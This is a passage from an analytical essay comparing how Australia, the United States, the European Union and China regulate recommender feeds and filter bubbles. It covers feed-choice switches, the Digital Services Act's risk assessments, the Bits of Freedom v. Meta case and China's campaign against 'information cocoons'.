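The feed choice is a small part of the Act. The wider duty requires online services to keep their users safe so far as is reasonably practicable. The draft applied it to social media, search engines, app stores, messaging, internet providers and some AI services, among others. It listed material and conduct that services must protect people from, including child abuse, threats of violence, support for terrorism and encouragement of suicide. For children, it added pornography, bullying, and material that promotes disordered eating or hostility to women.

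Neither list included narrowed exposure. The draft let the minister add other "material or conduct" that may cause serious harm, but a narrow feed would be hard to fit into that category because every item in it may be harmless. If Sunstein's football fan who never sees the news is harmed, the harm comes from what is missing from the feed.

The draft did treat recommender systems as a problem for children. It classed them, along with endless feeds and like counts, as features with "negative behavioural impacts", and barred social media services from using them on anyone under 16. This concern has more to do with compulsive use and self-esteem than with narrow information.

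Companies would also have to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks" of harm from their services. UTS (2026) points out that this could conceivably cover any type of risk, but doubts that it would cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, because the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct. Risks to democracy and elections are central to the European Union's law. Australia's main response to filter bubbles is therefore the switch, which leaves the decision to each user.

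### Control or censorship?

Albanese said of the plan, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, wrote that vaguely defined harms and the threat of huge fines would "push platforms to censor lawful speech". ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports both objections.

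The two sides were largely talking about different parts of the Act. A switch doesn't remove posts from a platform, and someone who chooses the followed feed can still search for anything else. The charge of censorship concerns the wider duty, where it has some basis. The draft listed encouraging a criminal offence as a serious harm, which might cover a post urging people to join a peaceful but unlawful protest. The minister could add to the list after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the official who enforces the law, but did not have to follow that advice. Companies had to consider cost and privacy, among other things, when deciding what was reasonably practicable, but the draft did not mention freedom of expression. A company could therefore face a large fine for leaving up a harmful post but none under this duty for removing a lawful one.

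The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that the responsible government department itself warned that services might moderate content more strictly than intended, and hoped to prevent this with guidance. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, also object to the broad definitions and expect the right to sue to lead to frivolous lawsuits.

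"Blank check" is still an exaggeration. Most of the listed harms involve violence, abuse or crime, and the draft exempted lawful private communications between consenting adults. The bill also changed before it passed. The version that the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) had a category of excluded material, so the Act may protect more speech than the draft did.

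### The American bill

Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in October 2019 with bipartisan support. The bill took its name from Pariser's term but restricted the data a platform could use rather than the accounts it could show.

The bill defined an "opaque algorithm" as a ranking system that used data about a person that they had not expressly provided for that purpose, such as their browsing history or past locations. An "input-transparent algorithm" could not use such data, but it could use search terms, saved preferences and the person's current location. A large platform with an opaque algorithm would have had to tell users that it used one, offer an input-transparent version, and display a prominent icon for switching between the two. The personalised version could have remained the default. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer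 protection law, would have enforced the rule.

In effect, the bill let people turn off ranking by revealed preference while keeping ranking by stated preference. Suppose a woman follows her sister and a football club, and has watched a lot of dieting videos. If she chose the followed feed in Australia, she would see posts only from her sister and the club, but the app might put her sister's posts about dieting first because she lingers on them. Under the American bill, the app could not use her viewing history this way, but it could show her a stranger's dieting video because it was popular overall. Fix Our Feeds had asked for both protections.

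Thune reintroduced the bill in 2021, and members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a children's online safety package that included the bill's main provisions. The House never voted on the package, so it lapsed when that Congress ended.

### What American courts would allow

The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, also from July 2024, affects how any such law could work. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms express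 themselves when they select and order posts by their own standards, much as newspapers do, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of opinion.

This makes Sunstein's remedies harder to defend in court. A law that made Facebook show conservatives more liberal news would have the purpose that Kagan ruled out. A switch is easier to defend, because it leaves the company's own feed in place and lets users decide whether to read it. A court might still find that it burdens the company's speech, because the company has to build a second feed. But under American law, regulation is safer when it is justified by users' choice rather than by what citizens need.

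The majority also said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' online behaviour, without applying any standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that such feeds might have less protection. A feed that follows only user preferences may therefore be the easiest kind to regulate, because it expresses no view of the company's. Real feeds are harder to classify. TikTok spaces out similar videos and X demotes authors who keep reappearing, and the companies can present these decisions as editorial judgment.

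In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law restricting personalised feeds for children, partly because NetChoice had not shown that the feeds were expressive in general.

### Will people use the switch?

Few figures exist on how many users switch personalisation off, and they vary widely. In 2016, after making a ranked timeline the default, Twitter said only about 2 per cent of users had turned it off. About a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier's 2023 experiment were already using the chronological feed. How the choice was presented may explain part of the difference, since Twitter's original switch was in the settings menu, while by 2023 the two feeds had tabs at the top of the screen. Gauthier's participants had also volunteered for a study, so they may not represent X users in general. Neither figure is a good guide to Australia, where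 platforms are supposed to ask every user to choose.

Platforms have a reason to steer people towards recommendations. In the 2020 Meta experiment, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. If the minister's rules do not control the wording and design of the notification, a company could make keeping recommendations look much more attractive than turning them off, or keep asking until the user agrees.

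The people who turn personalisation off may also be those who least need to, since X users who had already turned the algorithm off were more interested in news than other users. Turning it off doesn't change whom people follow, which is one reason switching off X's algorithm did not undo its earlier effects. Facebook's chronological feed was no better balanced between the two political sides than its ranked feed.

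In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the neuroscientist Mark Williams calls the choice of feed "a meaningful step toward restoring autonomy". This seems right, because people who choose the followed feed have picked its accounts and know roughly what it leaves out. The followed feed therefore lacks the features that made Pariser's bubble objectionable. But it may be closer to Sunstein's Daily Me than the personalised feed it replaces. Someone who follows only friends and football clubs will see no news unless one of them posts it, whereas a recommender system might occasionally have shown them some.

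A choice between only two feeds is also crude. An expert quoted by Scimex says some people want a feed mostly of accounts they follow, with a limited number of recommendations. The ADM+S Centre calls an off switch a sensible start but suggests letting people choose among feeds from different suppliers, as Bluesky does. For instance, a news organisation could run a feed of verified reporting, and a university could run one about research. People who dislike the platform's ranking could then discover new things without it, though choosing feeds would take more effort than using a single switch.

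The default could also affect what people post. If most users had a chronological feed, politicians and publishers would gain less from the angry posts that Munger thinks ranking encourages. This is a reason to prefer the opt-in rule that Fix Our Feeds originally wanted, although nobody has tested such a rule across a whole country.

Australia could soon provide much better evidence on how people use such a choice. The draft allowed the eSafety Commissioner to make companies report how well their measures were working. The Commissioner could ask each platform how many people chose each feed, how many ignored the question, and how many had changed their minds a month later.

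## The European Union and China: holding platforms to outcomes

A switch like the one planned in Australia only changes the feeds of people who use it. Outcome-based regulation makes a platform responsible for the effects of its system, whatever each user chose. The European Union and China both have such rules, and both also require platforms to let users turn personalisation off. They differ mainly in who judges the outcome. In the EU, a large platform first assesses the risks of its own service, and auditors, regulators and courts can then find fault with its work. In China, the government decides what a good feed contains and checks whether companies provide it.

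### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

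Article 27 applies to smaller platforms too. According to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, it requires a platform's terms and conditions to set out in plain language the main criteria its recommender system uses and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers such options, users must be able to reach them easily and change their choice at any time.

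Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system without profiling. Profiling means using software to infer things about a person, such as their interests, from their personal data. A feed without profiling could show everyone in Portugal the day's most popular videos, so it need not be chronological. Article 38 is therefore closer to the American bill, which restricted the data a platform could use, than to Australia's feed of followed accounts.

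The outcome-based rules are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include harm to civic discourse and elections, and to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression and media pluralism. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the assessment must consider the design of the company's recommender systems. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks, which may mean changing the ranking. Outside auditors check its work, and it must publish the results.

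Suppose a video service finds that most of its users under 25 saw nothing about an election in the month before the vote. The videos they saw broke no rules, and no users complained. Under the DSA, the service would still have to consider whether the omission harmed civic discourse. It might add a link to election information or reserve some slots for news, or it might argue that young people got their news elsewhere. The company chooses its response first, but the Commission can reject it.

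### How platforms assess their own feeds

Before the DSA became law in 2022, TikTok said in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that it mixes other kinds of video with those a person is known to like. It was worried about repetition that could upset people, such as a run of break-up videos for someone whose relationship had just ended. This kind of variety could make the feed less upsetting without affecting what users know about politics. A company that relied on it in a risk assessment could truthfully report that it diversifies its feed, even if it had never checked whether users saw any news.

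The Commission has criticised Meta's assessment of Facebook and Instagram for a different omission. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that Meta had not adequately assessed how addictive design affects users' physical and mental wellbeing. The features included highly personalised recommendations, which the Commission thought could put people on "autopilot". The findings are not final, and they concern compulsive use rather than a narrow range of information.

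In an earlier case more closely related to civic discourse, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over risks to Romania's presidential election. But it suspected that outsiders had manipulated the recommender system, which is a different problem from a system that follows users' preferences too closely.

The Commission has also been slow to explain what the rules on user control require. According to Fabbri, by the end of July 2026 it had published no official interpretation of the rule that users must be able to switch feeds easily. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into how people use recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling. By then, the largest platforms had been required to offer that feed for two years.

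### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A Dutch court ruled on the switch before the Commission did. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, argued that Meta had made them hard to use. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta hid the feed without profiling behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between certain sections.

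Bits of Freedom used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands was holding a national election on 29 October 2025. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. The judges reasoned that people have to take deliberate action to leave the profiled feed, so opening another section of the app cannot count as a decision to return to it. Asking people to choose repeatedly also causes "choice fatigue". Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Meta had to keep a user's choice when they moved around the service or reopened it, and to put the option where people could easily find it.

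The court gave Meta two weeks to comply. An AFP report on SpaceDaily put the penalty at €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta argued that any order should last only until the election, 27 days after the ruling, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both points, the order would have expired long before Meta carried it out.

Bits of Freedom (2025) reported on 28 October, the day before the vote, that an appeal court had extended Meta's deadline to 31 December. Dutch users therefore went through the election without the changes that the court had considered urgent. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, but about 4 per cent of users still did not have them in mid-March.

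Meta also appealed, but dropped nearly all its objections the day before the hearing and disputed only whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the ruling, as Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which is less than Meta's average hourly revenue in 2024. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the old design back.

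The ruling protects people's choice of how a platform selects information, rather than an outcome. Part of the court's reasoning was that this choice is fundamental to people's freedom to inform themselves, which elections depend on. Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that Meta's feed had narrowed what anyone saw or changed anyone's vote. A claim that Meta had failed to reduce a risk to civic discourse would have needed far more evidence, and a court could hardly have decided it in a few weeks.

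### China's rules of 2022

China required an off switch earlier than the EU, and for more services. Four government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them into English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Under Article 17, recommendation services of every size must let users turn recommendations off or get ones that ignore their personal characteristics. Users must also be able to choose or delete the labels a service has attached to them, such as "football" or "new parent".

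Less than three weeks after the rules took effect, Li (2022) complained in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth* that most apps had hidden the switch deep in their settings. The fine for breaking Article 17 is at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, and applies only in serious cases or if a company refuses to correct the problem. Meta risked about eight times as much for each day of delay in the Netherlands. The Chinese agencies can also suspend a service's updates, which would probably worry a company more than the fine.

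Article 12 of the rules only encourages services to remove duplicates and spread similar items out, but Article 11 requires them to display information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. In Chinese official language, these are the values the Communist Party promotes. A service could meet this obligation by putting the same official news at the top of everyone's screen, even if the rest of the feed had little variety.

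### The campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024, the same four agencies began a campaign against several abuses of algorithms, including repetitive recommendations, manipulated rankings and charging existing customers higher prices (The Standard, *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*). Companies had until 14 February 2025 to correct them. *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (Lim, 2024) describes the regulator's particular interest in "information cocoons", Sunstein's term for a narrowed supply of information.

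Companies also received a checklist. A law firm's guide to it, Cai (蔡), in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, gives the main points on cocoons:

- Users can skip the screen that asks about their interests, and can later see and change the interests on record.
- The off switch is easy to find, works at once and does not stop people from using the app normally.
- The app does not keep asking people to turn recommendations back on.
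- Marking an item "not interested" makes similar items appear less often.
- The platform takes steps to vary its recommendations and keeps evidence of the results for inspectors.

The second and third points deal with the tactics that Bits of Freedom complained about in Amsterdam. *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers some support for the fourth. It used large-scale data and a mathematical model, and found that negative feedback helped people break out of repetitive content. Only the last point concerns the outcome itself, and it doesn't specify how much variety is enough.

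In May 2025 the regulator reported on what platforms had changed. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). The social shopping app Xiaohongshu had a similar tool and a one-click "Explore More" button for getting out of a cocoon. But an official admitted that some features were not working well and that the quality of recommendations was still too low.

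Douyin also published an explanation of its algorithm and later an interactive demonstration. The Chinese news report *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*, from 环球网, describes a slider that makes an imaginary user's recommendations more varied by adding randomness. This resembles reserving slots for exploration. The demonstration shows how the method works but not how much variation Douyin gives its real users.

Wang and Zhang (王 and 张, 2026), of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, write in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* that platforms bury the new tools in menus and hardly anyone uses them. If users find one but don't respond eagerly to the unfamiliar items, they say, the algorithm quickly narrows the feed again. They compare the brief change to a day trip outside the cocoon. Their article is an opinion piece without usage figures, but Trattner described the same conflict between users' instructions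 and their clicks on Western services.

The authorities have continued to press the issue. 中国互联网协会's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), an industry association standard issued in November 2025, covers how companies manage recommendation algorithms. 中国网信's *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), an article in the regulator's magazine, reported that major platforms had added tools for measuring and breaking information cocoons. It also described a January 2026 list of forbidden practices that had led to 63 improvements at delivery and other everyday services, though these concerned matters such as pay and delivery times rather than narrow feeds.

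| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Turning personalisation off | The largest platforms must offer a feed without profiling | Every recommendation service must offer a way |
| Variety | No required level; companies assess the risk | Encouraged in 2022, inspected since 2024 |
| Content that platforms must favour | None under the DSA's rules on recommendations | Information that fits "mainstream values" |
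| Who judges first | The company | The government |
| Who can overrule that judgement | The Commission and the courts | Mainly higher officials |
| Maximum fine in the rules | 6% of worldwide turnover | 100,000 yuan |

### Harm to people who made no choice

The best argument for regulating outcomes builds on Sunstein's point about harm to others, which a user's consent to their own feed cannot justify. Suppose a town of 100 voters is deciding whether to close its hospital. Seventy use personalised feeds that never mention the closure, while the other 30 have turned personalisation off and follow the local paper. If most of the 70 vote without knowing the facts, the 30 may lose their hospital too, even though they turned off personalisation and never agreed to the other voters' feeds.

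A Chinese version of the argument appears in 央视网's *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster. Weng Zhihao, who teaches journalism at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that information cocoons limit individuals' thinking and, when many people are in them, stop information flowing between groups, deepen prejudices and make rumours more damaging. Hostility may also spread from the internet to the street.

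This argument supports duties on platforms, though not on readers. People affect their neighbours in this way even without an algorithm. The 70 voters could have ignored the hospital in the age of newspapers, and few of us would want a law that made them read about it. A duty on the platform would not make them read anything, because it applies to the company. The company's single design decision affected all 70 feeds, and it could change that decision without taking any choice away from the voters.

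It also explains why an off switch is not enough, since someone who never opens the app can still lose the hospital. But like Sunstein's version, it depends on how feeds affect people, and the main objections to outcome-based rules start with that question.

### How much variety is enough?

A regulator can enforce an outcome only if it can recognise it, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a feed is diverse enough. Suppose eight of the ten videos in a feed are about cooking and two are about football. After the user presses a cocoon-breaking button, four are about cooking, two about football, two about history and two about space. The feed is more varied, but it still contains no news. Another feed might cover ten political subjects, all from one party's viewpoint, and a platform that measured diversity by counting subjects would give it the highest score.

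The DSA deals with this problem by letting each company choose its own measure. The company must explain how it assessed the risk, and auditors and the Commission can object. Methods can then improve as research does, but a company can also pick the measure that makes its feed look best. China has no threshold either, so companies have to guess what inspectors will accept. Wang and Zhang want independent bodies to test and rank the cocoon-breaking tools. That would show which tools people can find and use, but not whether their feeds become more varied.

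Article 38 could help, because it already requires the largest platforms to offer a version without profiling. Auditors could randomly assign volunteers to one version or the other for a month, then compare the number of subjects they see, the share of news and the share of political content from the other side. Publishing all three results would make it harder for a company to cite only the most flattering one. The comparison would show what profiling changes, and people could then debate whether those changes are acceptable. The version without profiling would not necessarily be better, since Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material than its ranked one.

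### Acting on weak evidence

Most of the experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X found small effects on attitudes or none, so critics can fairly ask what harm these rules prevent. Supporters can reply that short experiments miss slow effects, but if a regulator cannot detect the harm, it also cannot tell whether its rules have reduced it.

The DSA requires companies to consider foreseeable harm as well as proven harm, but their countermeasures have to be proportionate. Weak evidence can justify a small measure that is easy to reverse, such as making an app remember which feed a person chose, but it can't easily justify making a platform fill a third of every feed with politics. The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, which may eventually provide better evidence.

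Chinese officials do not have to meet a similar test before acting, and some of the public arguments for action go well beyond the evidence. In *别让算法“锁”住青年婚育观* (Chang and Fang [常 and 方], 2026), a *People's Daily* commentator interviews Fang, a university official, about a survey of 2,823 people aged 18 to 35, in which 76.6 per cent said social media had influenced their views on marriage and having children. The interview blames cocoons for spreading fear of marriage and unrealistic expectations of partners. But the survey figure does not show whether recommendations narrowed what anybody saw, or in which direction people's views changed. Fang also says that social media has broken up a single traditional account of marriage, which is the opposite of narrowing.

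### Who decides what people should see?

Fang also proposes that platforms promote creators with healthy views of marriage and remove posts that stir up hostility between men and women or exaggerate family conflict. China's current five-year plan promotes "positive" attitudes to marriage and childbearing. This approach seems aimed more at the conclusions readers might reach than at how narrowly they read. It would treat a young woman as trapped in a cocoon if she read mostly about other women's reasons for staying single, but apparently not if she read mostly approved stories about happy families.

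Some Chinese writers state this concern openly. Jiang (蒋), in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, lists information cocoons among the features of recommender systems that make it harder to spread the Party's ideology. In December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen (庄, 2026), the head of the Cyberspace Administration, named cocoons, addiction and bias as risks of algorithms in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*. The article also calls for mainstream opinion to lead the whole of cyberspace, and reports that official campaigns removed 828 million items of illegal or harmful information between 2021 and 2025. Such removals limit the range of material that a feed can show.

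Platforms have adjusted to these priorities. Li, Lei and Zhou (李, 雷 and 周) report in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* that Weibo's chief executive told a forum hosted by the regulator in March 2025 that news organisations had supplied 96 per cent of the current-affairs topics on its trending list in 2024. Weibo also gives extra weight to original posts that these organisations label. In September, the regulator took action against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip dominate their trending lists, Li (2025) reports in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*. Sunstein might sympathise with the wish for less gossip and more public affairs, but he wanted people to meet their opponents' arguments, and a government that removes those arguments cannot provide that.

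The EU is better protected against this danger. The DSA does not list opinions that a feed should promote, and it requires companies to treat threats to free expression and media pluralism as risks too. Companies can challenge the Commission in court. A private group such as Bits of Freedom can enforce some of the rules even when governments have not acted.

The danger remains, though, because "civic discourse" is vague and the Commission is a political body. A company that fears a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover could demote lawful but heated posts and call this risk reduction. No official would have ordered it, and the people whose posts lost readers might never find out why. The Commission could limit the problem by making companies publish what kinds of lawful posts their measures demote, and by letting outside researchers check whether one political side loses more readers than the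 other.
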